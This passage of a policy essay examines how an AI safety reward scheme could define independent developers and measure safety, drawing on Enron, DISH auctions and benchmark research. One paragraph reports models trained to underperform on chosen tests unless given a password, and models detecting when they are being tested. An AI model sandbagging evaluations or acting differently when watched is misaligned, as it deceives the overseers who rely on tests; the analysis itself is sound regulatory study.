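| Fixed cap | Incumbents hold more than a set share, such as 25% or 50% | Loans, supply contracts and options to buy shares later |
| EU partner firm | It is too big once it adds in part of an owner with 25% to 50% | An owner with 24.9% |
| EU linked firm | It is too big once it adds in all of a majority or dominant owner | Dependence that falls short of dominant influence |
| US voting stock | One owner has 50% of the votes, or a block that is large compared with the others | Shares without votes |
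| US blocking rights | A minority owner can block ordinary business decisions | Vetoes over a merger, a sale or new investors, which SBA allows |
| US economic dependence | One firm provided at least 70% of its revenue over three years | A firm at 69%, and most dependence on a supplier |
| US subcontractor | Another firm does the main work, or the developer relies on it unusually heavily | A developer that does just enough of the work itself |

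A 49% stake can lead to opposite results under the American rule. SmallGovCon's *SBA Affiliation Rules* describes a 2011 case in which one man owned 51% of a company called Manroy and an investor owned the other 49%. SBA's appeals office explained that two parties are not affiliated unless their control overlaps, even if some usual warning signs are present. LexBlog describes another case in which two brothers held 49% of a company and could stop its meetings from reaching a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. An SBA office found that this gave them control.

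Pell, the small developer in the earlier examples, might pass if its founder held 51% and Northgate had no special rights. It would probably fail if hundreds of small investors held the 51%, because Northgate would then be by far the largest shareholder.

The 70% threshold suits a subcontractor that gets most of its revenue from a single customer. Pell, however, depends on a supplier. Even with a thousand customers, it might have to close if Northgate stopped providing its computing. The SBA can consider dependence on a supplier, but it has no numerical threshold for it. An AI scheme would need one, for example one based on the share of a developer's computing that comes from one incumbent and that the developer couldn't replace within six months.

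SBA also has a rule for companies that start again under a new name. If key employees of one firm set up another in the same field, and the old firm supplies it with contracts or money, SBA may treat the two as affiliated. This rule would almost cover the company that Pell's engineers joined after Pell went bankrupt. But that company's support came from Northgate, not from Pell, so an AI rule would also have to cover support from the old firm's backers.

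Judging control takes a lot of work, and SBA (2023) dropped the tests based on management and shared interests for most of its loan programmes, keeping only the ownership test. It still uses the fuller test for contracts.

### How Enron kept its wind farms

In January 1997 the energy company Enron bought Zond, which owned large stakes in several wind farms that sold power at PURPA's preferential rates. Enron was also about to buy Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, and that would have put the wind farms over the 50% limit on utility ownership. So in May Enron sold a half share in three of them to a new entity called RADR.

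RADR's investors were friends of Enron executives. According to the SEC's 2002 complaint against Michael Kopper, one of those executives, he and Enron's finance chief recruited Kopper's partner, along with a Houston estate agent and a friend of the finance chief's wife. The finance chief lent money to Kopper, who lent it to some of the friends to invest. An Enron subsidiary lent RADR another $16.4 million. Kopper later pleaded guilty to fraud and, according to the SEC, his plea covered RADR.

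FERC, the federal energy regulator, had a test that looked sensible. A utility could have no more than half the control of a plant and no more than half of its "stream of benefits", which mostly meant profits and losses. Enron formally held exactly half of each. But it had also lent RADR 97% of the capital RADR started with, guaranteed it a minimum return and kept an option to buy the wind farms back. Enron didn't treat the deal as a sale in its own accounts.

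FERC could have noticed much of this from Enron's own paperwork, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Committee Staff Investigation of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Oversight of Enron* (2002). Although Enron didn't reveal that its executives controlled RADR, it disclosed the loan, the repurchase option, a promise to cover certain taxes, and fees that RADR and Enron's joint wind farms would pay an Enron affiliate for land and maintenance. Engineers and other technical staff reviewed such applications, usually without anyone who understood finance, and FERC approved all three within seven weeks.

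FERC's reasoning was also circular. It left the fees and loan payments out of Enron's benefits because it presumed, from each party formally having half the control, that Enron and RADR had bargained independently. Yet the one-sided fees and loan were the best evidence that RADR was not independent. SBA's rule would have avoided this mistake because it treats an option to buy shares as if the holder had already exercised it.

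In July 2000 Enron bought back RADR, having paid the friends about $4.5 million in distributions and gains. It now openly owned more than half of the wind farms, so it needed another way to keep them eligible. A utility's parent company could exceed the limit if the SEC had exempted it from certain other rules, and FERC treated a good-faith application as sufficient until the SEC decided. Enron had applied in April 2000 and showed little interest in getting an answer. The application was still pending two and a half years later. Each agency told the Senate investigators that checking Enron's good faith was the other's job.

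The SEC eventually ruled against Enron's claims, as projectfinance.law's *SEC Signals Tougher Stance On PUHCA Exemptions* describes. FERC opened its own investigation in October 2002, after the Senate committee announced a hearing. The investigation ended in a settlement worth $51 million to $58 million to electricity customers. FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Offers of Settlement* (2003) did not decide whether the wind farms had ever qualified. The judge had recommended rejecting that part of the deal because it left the integrity of the whole system in doubt. FERC answered that customers were getting roughly what they would have won at trial.

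FERC had also begun to audit other plants. In June 2003, a month before it approved the settlement, it asked ten of them for a chart of every owner up the chain and for proof that any reported sale had taken place. An AI agency could ask for both before it approved a developer, along with a list of loans, options and supply contracts. The agency would still have a harder job than FERC, because RADR did nothing except hold its shares, whereas a captive AI developer could have real staff, customers and research.

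### DISH and the two small bidders

In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned licences to use radio frequencies. Companies with revenues below $15 million a year could get 25% off. DISH, a satellite television company, had revenues of about $13 billion.

Two companies, SNR and Northstar, entered the auction as very small businesses. They had formed 14 and 8 days before the application deadline and had no officers or directors. DISH held 85% of each company's equity and supplied about 98% of the money for their bids. The two companies won 702 of the 1,614 licences with bids totalling $13.3 billion, then claimed a discount of $3.3 billion.

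The FCC's rules depended on control, and DISH's 85% stake formally gave it none. The FCC therefore applied six questions about control that it had first set out in 1963. An ownership cap of 50% would have settled the matter without them.

| Question | What the FCC found |
|---|---|
| Who runs the business from day to day? | DISH managed almost everything, from building signal towers to marketing |
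| Who hires and fires? | The bidders needed DISH's permission to pay anyone more than $200,000 a year |
| Can the company freely use its equipment? | DISH would choose the wireless technology and hadn't yet done so |
| Who pays the bills? | DISH did, and it limited borrowing from anyone else to $25 million |
| Who receives the profits? | DISH would, until the bidders had repaid billions of dollars in loans |
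| Who makes the big decisions? | DISH, including when to build a network and whether to sell the company |

The contracts also contained statements that SNR and Northstar were in charge. The FCC gave these little weight because other clauses made them meaningless. For example, the bidders could dismiss DISH as manager without cause only by giving a year's notice and repaying its loans at a higher interest rate.

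The most revealing clause gave the owners a 30-day window, five years after they received the licences, in which they could make DISH buy their shares at a guaranteed profit. If they didn't sell then, they would have to repay loans that they had almost no chance of repaying. Five years was also when a small bidder could first sell to a large company without giving back its discount. The FCC had warned in 1994 that it might treat a very similar arrangement as a transfer of control.

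The FCC refused the discount in 2015. The bidders then paid full price for some licences and gave up the rest. On appeal, Judge Pillard (2017), in *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, upheld the finding that DISH controlled the bidders, though she called the reasoning on the third question "relatively thin". She also held that the FCC had given the bidders no fair warning that it would deny them a chance to fix their contracts, and the court sent the case back.

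The bidders had one precedent in their favor. Years earlier, FCC staff had given a discount to Denali Spectrum, although a large company held 85% of it and managed its business. The staff hadn't published any reasons, and the court held that an unexplained approval doesn't bind the agency. Still, it is easy to see why companies believed the structure was acceptable. An AI agency could avoid this problem by publishing a short explanation each time it approves a developer with an incumbent among its investors.

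SNR and Northstar came back in 2018 with new contracts. These removed DISH as manager, turned most of the debt into preferred shares and gave the companies longer to sell, with a second opportunity in the sixth year. But DISH could still block significant borrowing, and it gained the right to stop the companies from leasing out their frequencies. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, the FCC refused the discount again in 2020 because the companies owed DISH the same amount under a different name. The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in *Northstar Wireless, LLC v. FCC* (2022). The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the two supposedly separate companies had changed their contracts in almost identical ways.

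SNR's owners used their right to sell to DISH in November 2021, and Northstar's did the same in October 2022. The FCC had predicted this seven years earlier. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

The control test kept DISH from getting the $3.3 billion. The companies also paid about $500 million for giving up licences, as Neenan reported in *AWS-3 Re-Auction Clears $2.9 Billion* (2026). DISH's parent, EchoStar, avoided further payment because the second sale of those licences raised more than $3.5 billion, according to Neenan's *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion* (2026).

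But the question of control took seven years to settle. Radio frequencies keep their value during a long dispute, and these sold for slightly more in 2026 than in 2015. An AI model is out of date within a year or so, so an honest small developer waiting even two years for a ruling might not survive. A test for AI has to be much faster than the FCC's, even if it is sometimes wrong.

### What ties AI companies together

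OpenAI and Anthropic are incumbents themselves, so a scheme for independent developers would exclude them regardless of who owned them. Their contracts are still useful examples, because more is publicly known about them than about most small developers' contracts.

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares, rights to some of the revenue, and various rights to consultation, some control and exclusive dealings. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about them.

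Exclusivity has since become less important. Microsoft lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through the cloud in April 2026, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. OpenAI now also rents computing from Amazon, Oracle and others. Microsoft still has a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and receives a fifth of OpenAI's revenue until the payments reach $38 billion. OpenAI has also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

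Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI under these contracts in the year to June 2026 and another $10 billion in the next three months, almost 11% of its total revenue for that quarter, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*.

Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, and its share has shrunk since. Jacobs explains in *Microsoft now owns 27% of OpenAI* that a non-profit foundation held 26% and kept control. A company in OpenAI's position would pass a 50% cap on an incumbent's stake but fail a 25% one, and in the EU Microsoft would count as a partner. The US Small Business Administration, however, presumes that two minority owners each have control when their voting blocks are nearly equal and together outweigh any other. If both stakes carried ordinary votes, Microsoft would have to rebut that presumption by pointing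 to the foundation's special powers.

Amazon and Google will hold 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic after its stock market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Anthropic would therefore meet a 25% cap on incumbent ownership if the cap applied to each incumbent separately, but not if it applied to their combined 28.4%. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8% by converting loans into shares, which would bring the total to more than a third. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has no board seat or observer and that neither company's shares carry votes, so neither would count as controlling Anthropic under a test based on voting stock.

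Anthropic's computing contracts are a stronger reason to doubt its independence. It has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. The total of $269 billion is about 23 times its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that the three companies' cloud services brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warned investors that the three can see its prices and could favour their own models.

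A developer that buys from three competing suppliers does not necessarily depend on any one of them, since each has less power than a sole supplier would. A long contract can restrict a developer, but it can also protect it. Northgate had power over Pell because it could end their contract at a month's notice, and a ten-year contract would have removed that threat. An agency would therefore learn more from a contract's terms than from the size of the bill. It should check who can end the contract and how quickly, what the developer owes if it leaves, and whether it can take its model elsewhere.

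Meta's deal with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, is the closest real case to Northgate's 49%. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work but stayed on Scale's board. The EU would treat Meta as a partner, because it counts capital as well as votes, and would add 49% of Meta's workforce to Scale's headcount, putting it far above the limit of 250. The stake would be allowed under a 50% cap. Under the American rule, it would matter less than Wang's position and any right Meta had to block decisions. Several of Scale's large customers began to move their work elsewhere, apparently because they didn't want a company so close to a rival to handle their data.

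An incumbent can also get a developer's key staff and the use of its technology without buying any shares. In March 2024 Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly to license technology from the start-up Inflection, and hired its founders and most of its staff. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August. Both start-ups survived as separate companies and may even have looked more independent on paper than before, although much of the team that built each company's models now worked for an incumbent.

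Ownership tests miss deals in which an incumbent hires a developer's staff without buying the company. Britain's competition authority looked at the substance of Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection and treated it as a merger, though it then allowed the deal. For a safety scheme, the loss of staff is a problem in itself, because the certificate may rest on the work of people who have left. The agency could require a developer to requalify whenever, say, a third of its research staff move to one incumbent within a year. It would also have to check whose model the developer was selling afterwards. The SBA's subcontractor test would help with this, since a company that only resells an incumbent's model isn't doing the main work.

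### Following $1 billion back to the buyer

Suppose the law now requires Northgate itself to buy $1 billion of AI services a year from qualifying developers. Northgate buys all of them from Pell, in which it holds 49%. Pell spends $600 million on Northgate's cloud and $300 million on wages and other costs, which leaves a profit of $100 million.

Northgate gets back the $600 million, plus 49% of the profit:

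$600 million + (0.49 × $100 million) = $649 million

About 65 cents of every dollar returns to the buyer. Northgate receives the $49 million as cash only if Pell pays out its profit; otherwise, it makes Northgate's shares more valuable. Not all of the $600 million in revenue is profit, because Northgate has to run the computers, but that may cost very little if it has spare capacity.

Northgate gets back twelve times as much money through the cloud contract as through its shares. If it sold its whole stake, it would still get back $600 million through the contract. An ownership cap would therefore limit only the smaller flow.

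Northgate can also shift profit between itself and Pell by changing Pell's computing bill. If it raises the bill by $100 million, Pell's profit disappears and Northgate receives $700 million instead of $649 million. The extra $51 million comes from Pell's other shareholders.

| Test | Does it catch Northgate and Pell? |
|---|---|
| 50% ownership cap | No |
| 25% ownership cap | Yes |
| EU definition | Yes, because Pell must add in 49% of Northgate |
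| FERC's control and benefits test | No, if it counts only profits. Probably, if it counts payments for computing |
| US voting stock test | Yes if the other 51% is widely scattered, but not if one founder holds it |
| US economic dependence test | Yes if Northgate is Pell's only customer. If Pell also sells $500 million to others, Northgate's share is 67% and Pell escapes the presumption |
| US subcontractor test | Yes if Pell resells Northgate's model. Unclear if Pell only rents computers |
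| The FCC's six questions | Probably, if Northgate can cut off Pell's computing at short notice |

The 25% cap and the EU definition catch the example, but Northgate could cut its stake to 24% and escape both. It would give up $25 million of Pell's profit and still get back $624 million. The last three tests cover more than ownership, but their results depend on facts that an agency would have to investigate.

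### The case for excluding incumbents' partners

A strict ownership rule, such as a 25% cap, would have stopped both historical schemes at the first stage, without any inquiry into friends, loans or put options. Enron admitted that it still held 50% of its wind farms, and DISH admitted to holding 85% of each bidder. The rule would also have made clear to honest applicants whether they qualified, which the FCC's six questions did not.

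A strict rule also shuts out developers that need an incumbent's money for good reasons. Training a competitive model takes a lot of computing, and incumbents own much of the supply. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, for example, partly because of concerns about safety, and the company later took billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. If a scheme had barred incumbents' capital at the time, Anthropic might have had to choose between the scheme's benefits and the computing it needed. A developer that chose the benefits might have stayed independent, but with a model too weak to attract users.

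A strict independence test can raise prices. If hospitals must buy a fifth of their AI from independent developers and only two developers pass the test, those two can charge a lot. An agency that sets a strict test should start with a small quota and increase it as more developers qualify.

A deeper objection is that excluding incumbents misses the main source of risk. The leading developers train the most capable models, which are the most likely to cause catastrophic harm. The scheme could make Pell's record-keeping software very safe without changing how Northgate trains its largest model. Northgate would lose a fifth of its hospital sales however safe it was, so the scheme would give it no reason to become safer.

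Supporters of excluding incumbents from rewards can reply that governments can impose legal duties and fines on large developers while rewarding small ones, and that paying incumbents may fund little safety work they weren't going to do anyway. Independent developers also give hospitals an alternative if an incumbent's model turns out to be dangerous. This reply works fairly well for everyday errors in hospital software. For catastrophic risk, it works only if the duties on incumbents exist and are enforced, and the US federal bills that would create them have not passed.

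The objection is strongest against a scheme that uses one eligibility test for every benefit. A guaranteed share of hospital sales is meant to build up alternatives to the incumbents, so giving it to incumbents or their partners makes little sense. But a subsidy for outside safety testing may do the most good at the company with the most dangerous model. A government could therefore open the subsidy to everyone and apply the independence test only to the guaranteed sales. If it limited how much subsidy each company could claim, it would still need an affiliation rule to stop an incumbent from claiming once for every subsidiary.

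### Barring only some purchases

A narrower rule would let Pell qualify but stop Northgate from counting its purchases from Pell. Pell could take Northgate's capital and sell to hospitals with the scheme's support, but Northgate would have to spend its $1 billion elsewhere. This removes the circular payment and harms developers with incumbent investors less. Northgate would still profit when hospitals buy from Pell, so the rule suits a scheme whose main buyers are incumbents.

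Two incumbents could get around the rule by buying from each other's affiliates. Northgate would buy from a developer that a rival cloud company controls, and the rival would buy from Pell. Each purchase would be between unaffiliated companies, so both incumbents would meet their duty, but most of the money would stay within their two groups. To prevent this, the rule would have to bar an incumbent from counting purchases from any incumbent's affiliate, much as PURPA added all utilities' shares together.

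The agency could instead give Northgate credit only for money that doesn't come back to it, which in the example is $351 million of its $1 billion. To meet the full duty at the same proportions, Northgate would have to buy about $2.85 billion of services from Pell. If Pell moved its computing to an unrelated supplier, only the $49 million would return and Northgate would get credit for $951 million. Northgate would then have a good reason to let Pell leave its cloud. The rule would also work against an incumbent that held no shares in the developer.

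The main drawback of a test based on Pell's computing bill is that it discourages Pell from renting from Northgate even when Northgate is the cheapest supplier. Pell could also hide the payments by renting from a middleman that rents from Northgate, so the agency would have to ask where the computers were and who owned them. Checking one large bill that is already in Pell's accounts is still easier than judging six aspects of control.

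Investors' rights also need a narrower rule, because few companies will put billions into a developer without some protection. SBA's list is a reasonable start, since it allows an investor to veto a merger, a sale, a bankruptcy or the arrival of new shareholders without being treated as having control. DISH held 19 investor protections, and the FCC found that they went well beyond what a purely financial investor needs. An AI agency could publish a closed list of permitted vetoes and treat any other veto as control, especially one over borrowing, suppliers or the release of a model. SBA's list would need changes, because an incumbent that can refuse new shareholders can keep a developer short of money and dependent on the incumbent's computing.

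A time limit is another possible compromise. SBA generally lets two firms bid together for only two years before it treats the joint venture's partners as affiliated. Under a separate programme, a large firm can help a small one through an approved agreement without that help alone making them affiliated. An AI scheme could similarly let an incumbent hold 40% of a young developer if the stake had to fall below 25% within five years. But a fixed date can be exploited. Under the DISH contracts, the owners had arranged to sell on the first day they could do so without repaying the discount. The scheme would therefore have to remove a developer that sold itself to the incumbent at the end of the five years and make it repay part of what it had received.

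Developers also need to know how these rules apply before they sign a contract with an investor. After the first court ruling, the FCC gave SNR and Northstar 90 days to renegotiate but resisted their demand for repeated talks with its staff. It had argued earlier that a second chance would weaken the incentive to comply from the start. That concern is fair when a company has already claimed billions of dollars, but it applies much less to a developer that shows the agency a draft contract in advance. An agency that responded to such drafts within a month or two could spare honest developers most of the uncertainty of a control test.

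## Deciding whether a developer is safe enough to qualify

A developer with no ties to any incumbent can still sell a dangerous model, so the eligibility test has to cover safety as well as ownership. Because agencies cannot observe safety directly, they have to rely on a proxy measure, which developers can often improve without making their models safer.

### What an agency could measure

| Measure | How a developer can satisfy it without added safety | Cost to a small developer |
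|---|---|---|
| Published policies | Copy a rival's safety policy and ignore it | Low, mostly a lawyer's time |
| Spending | Relabel work it was already doing | Bearable if the rule sets a share of the budget, but not if it sets a large fixed sum |
| Processes, such as a risk review before each release | Hold every meeting and approve every release | High, because the reviewers should not be the people who built the model |
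| Test results | Train the model on similar questions, or choose easy tests | Low for automated questions, high for months of attacks by experts |
| Incidents | Avoid looking for them, or settle complaints privately | Low to report, but a good record takes a long time to build |

ARI's proposed tax credit relies on spending and a published policy, and California's procurement order relies largely on vendors' explanations of their safeguards. These policies and explanations have some value because an agency can later compare what a developer did with what it promised, but on their own they show only that the developer knows what it should say.

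Incident records are the most direct evidence of the harm the scheme is meant to prevent, but they favour companies with many customers. To show with 95% confidence that its software makes fewer than one serious error per million patient records, Pell would have to process about 3 million records without a serious error. At 10,000 records a day, that would take 300 days, and Pell would probably have replaced the model by then. A large incumbent might need only a day. A clean record is also very weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

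An agency would probably rely most on tests of the model, because they can reveal a problem before it hurts anybody. But a company can influence the outcome of these tests in many ways, starting with the definitions that decide which test applies.

### Fitting the definition

Yew and colleagues sort avoision under the EU's AI Act into three groups:

- **Leaving the law's scope.** The Act covers systems that work with some autonomy. A company could have an employee formally approve each of its system's decisions and argue that the system only gives advice. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so the harm might be the same. The seed producers who switched to radiation, mentioned earlier, left the scope of the EU's rules on genetic modification in much the same way.
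- **Using an exemption.** The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research and doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A company could move a product team's work into its research division and let the results drift back into its products. Japan used a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.
- **Moving to a lighter category.** General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations face extra duties. A company could train a model above that limit, use it to teach a smaller one below the limit, and release only the smaller one. Chrysler designed a small car for 2001 that counted as a "light truck", a category with looser environmental rules.

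Most of the AI examples are hypothetical, unlike the historical cases. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoision of the Act had been documented when they wrote, because companies were still working out how to respond to it. They do describe one real attempt under an older law, in which Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because the relevant work took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case.

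Under a reward scheme, companies want to get in instead of out, so some of these moves run backwards.

| Move | To escape a duty | To gain a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Describe an AI product as ordinary software | Describe ordinary software as AI and collect a subsidy for making it safe |
| Exemption | Call commercial work research | Claim a small developer's exemption from testing and keep the full payment |
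| Category | Keep a model just below the limit for strict duties | Enter a model in whichever category has the easiest test or the highest payment |

A company could try to benefit from both classifications by telling one agency that its product is AI and another that it isn't. A government could prevent this fairly easily by holding the company to the same description everywhere. Reward schemes also have an advantage over prohibitions, because a company that wants a reward has to apply for it, and the agency can make it prove that it falls within the scheme's scope. Under a prohibition, the regulator has to find the companies that have avoided the law's scope.

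### Do safety tests measure safety?

AI researchers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's 12 scores into a single capability score, using the weights that best captured how the models differed. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models.

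Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always means a safer result.

| Safety benchmark | What a model needs to do well | Correlation with capability |
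|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuse harmful requests despite tricks in the wording | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
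| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, which lets a company present an ordinary improvement in its model as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing".

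A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with models' general capability. For example, a model with fewer misconceptions is safer to ask for medical advice. But if an incentive scheme used such a benchmark, a developer could earn the reward by training a larger model, which customers were already paying it to do, so the reward might not lead to any additional safety work. The benchmark would also favour the companies that can afford the largest models.

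The negative correlations cause the opposite problem. A weak model can pass a weapons test because it isn't capable enough to help anyone build a weapon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which might count as less safe than the far older GPT-2 because GPT-2 couldn't design a weapon at all. Pell's record-keeping software might be perfectly safe in this respect, but the government would have paid Pell for the software's lack of capability rather than for safety work.

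The formula used to score a test can matter as much as the questions. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two common ways on the same set of questions. One measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with the models' accuracy because it rewards correct answers as well as calibration. The other, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%.

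The models in that study are out of date, so its exact figures don't describe current models. Newer research suggests that the problem goes beyond capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. In some cases, sharing a question format made two benchmarks agree more than covering the same subject did. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also cites work on format by Mou and colleagues, in which most models did worse on tasks that involved making a judgement than on tasks that involved writing something.

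Weak agreement between benchmarks may mean that some of them are bad, or that "bias" and "refusal" each cover several different things. Either way, an agency that requires "a recognised bias test" lets the developer choose the test, and that choice can determine whether the developer qualifies.

Tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, have similar faults. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these tests on models released in 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models. It would score this well because slightly over half of the records were unsafe and the usual score gives little credit for recognising harmless behaviour.

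Another of the tests, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. The small model Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of the 18 models compared on AgentHarm, but worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks measure different behaviour, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. The choice of test can therefore decide who qualifies.

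### Choosing which results to report

Developers already make that choice when they publish results. Some questions in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, are ambiguous and tempt a model to fall back on stereotypes, while others supply the answer in the text. Questions of the second kind mostly test reading, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on them had a 77% correlation with capability. They criticised Google DeepMind for presenting such results as evidence of safety. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks better than other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result that companies reported for recent commercial models.

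The companies may have chosen BBQ because it is well known and easy to run, not to hide worse results. But a payment would give them a reason to be selective, and Yew and colleagues expect developers to go "benchmark shopping" for tests that put their model in a convenient category. Suppose an unsafe model has a one-in-five chance of passing any given test. If the developer can run ten unrelated tests and report only the best result, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one pass to report.

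An agency can stop developers from gaming safety tests by naming the tests itself, requiring every result and changing the questions regularly. Developers will then lobby over which tests it names. The agency should also test the version customers use. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to do badly on chosen tests unless the prompt contained a password. They compare this to the devices Volkswagen fitted to its cars to reduce emissions during official tests. A developer could use the same method to hide a model's knowledge of weapons. Recent models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

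To avoid paying for capability, the agency could compare each model with others of similar ability. If models about as capable as Pell's score 70 on average and Pell's scores 78, the agency would reward the extra 8 points. But a developer could then gain by deliberately doing badly on the ability tests, so the agency would have to use the scores that the developer advertises to customers. It would also need to compare many models, because a pattern in a small sample can be misleading. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −64% between two safety measures among seven models, but this apparent trade-off disappeared when they had 18.

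### A pass mark or a prize

If the pass mark is 80 out of 100, a developer earns the same reward at 80 as at 95. Extra safety costs money, so a developer that cares only about profit stops at 80. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose adding a contest:

1. The regulator sets a minimum safety score and bans models that fall below it.
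2. Each developer decides how much to spend on safety and submits its model. It can't get this money back if it loses.
3. The regulator pairs the models that pass at random.
4. The safer model in each pair earns a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. The developer of the other model may still release it.

A developer now has a reason to beat the pass mark, because it doesn't know how good its opponent will be. Its best spending is

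b = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

In this formula, p is the cost of barely passing, v is what the premium is worth to the developer, and F(v) is the share of competitors that value the premium less. Developers that value the premium more also spend more, so F(v) is also the developer's chance of winning.

Suppose passing costs $50 million, and approval and the premium together are worth at most $100 million to any developer. Bornstein and colleagues work out a case in which these values are evenly spread. A developer that values the premium at $20 million then has a 55% chance of winning it and does best by spending about $55.5 million. The extra $5.5 million buys a chance at the premium that is worth about $11 million to the developer.

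In their calculations, the contest raises spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a pass mark alone. The comparison favors the contest because developers in the pass-mark version receive no premium. A flat payment to everyone who passed would also attract more developers, though it wouldn't lead any of them to do more than pass.

Some of the assumptions are doubtful:

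- **The developer and the regulator test with the same kind of data.** This lets developers predict their scores, but it also lets them train for the test.
- **One number can describe safety.** Bornstein and colleagues point to the Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies, which averages expert ratings in several areas. With an average, a developer can make up for poor resistance to attack with excellent paperwork. A separate minimum in each area would prevent that.
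- **More spending always buys more safety, at the same price for everyone.** To support the first half of this, they trained image classifiers on faces. As the minority group's share of the training data rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness fell from 22.6 to 9.4. That is good evidence for one narrow task. Nothing in it suggests that a start-up can buy safety as cheaply as an incumbent that already has the staff and computers.

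They also leave the design of a realistic testing procedure to future work, and that is probably the hardest part.

The contest could favour incumbents. Faster approval is worth more to a company with billions of dollars in sales, so that company would spend more and usually win. A fixed cash prize would reduce this advantage. Northgate could also enter several mediocre affiliates that just pass, which would improve Pell's chances of drawing an easy opponent. If only three or four developers take part and know each other's strengths, one that expects to lose will do the minimum.

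An agency could avoid these problems by paying developers for reaching set scores instead of making them compete. It might add $6 to every $100 of sales for a score of 80, $8 for 90 and $10 for 95. Developers would probably cluster just above each step, as Chinese manufacturers did at their tax threshold. The steps must also be wider than the test's margin of error, or the agency will be paying for luck. Graded rewards therefore suit things an agency can measure well, such as mistakes in patient records. For resistance to misuse, where different tests give such different results, a pass mark is the safer choice for now.

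### When a low standard reduces safety

A pass mark can lower safety if one company builds on another's model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer that invests first and a specialist that then adapts its AI for a particular use. Suppose Pell adapts Northgate's model. Without any rule, Northgate does 6 units of safety work and Pell does 4, for a total of 10. The government then requires Pell's finished product to have at least 9. Northgate knows that Pell must make up any shortfall, so it cuts its own work to 3. Pell does the remaining 6, and the total falls from 10 to 9.

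This drop in investment happens only when the standard is weak, meaning no higher than the level the companies would have reached on their own, and it doesn't happen if the rule applies only to the general-purpose developer. Suitable standards for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share. However, Tsoy finds that minimum standards cause no such drop in a model with competing businesses and negotiated fees.

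Neither result comes from observing real companies. Laufer and colleagues also assume strict penalties for missing the standard. A developer in a reward scheme can give up the reward, so Northgate would have less power to push work onto Pell. Still, an agency can guard against the problem by setting a minimum for the model Pell buys as well as the product it sells.

### What testing costs a small developer

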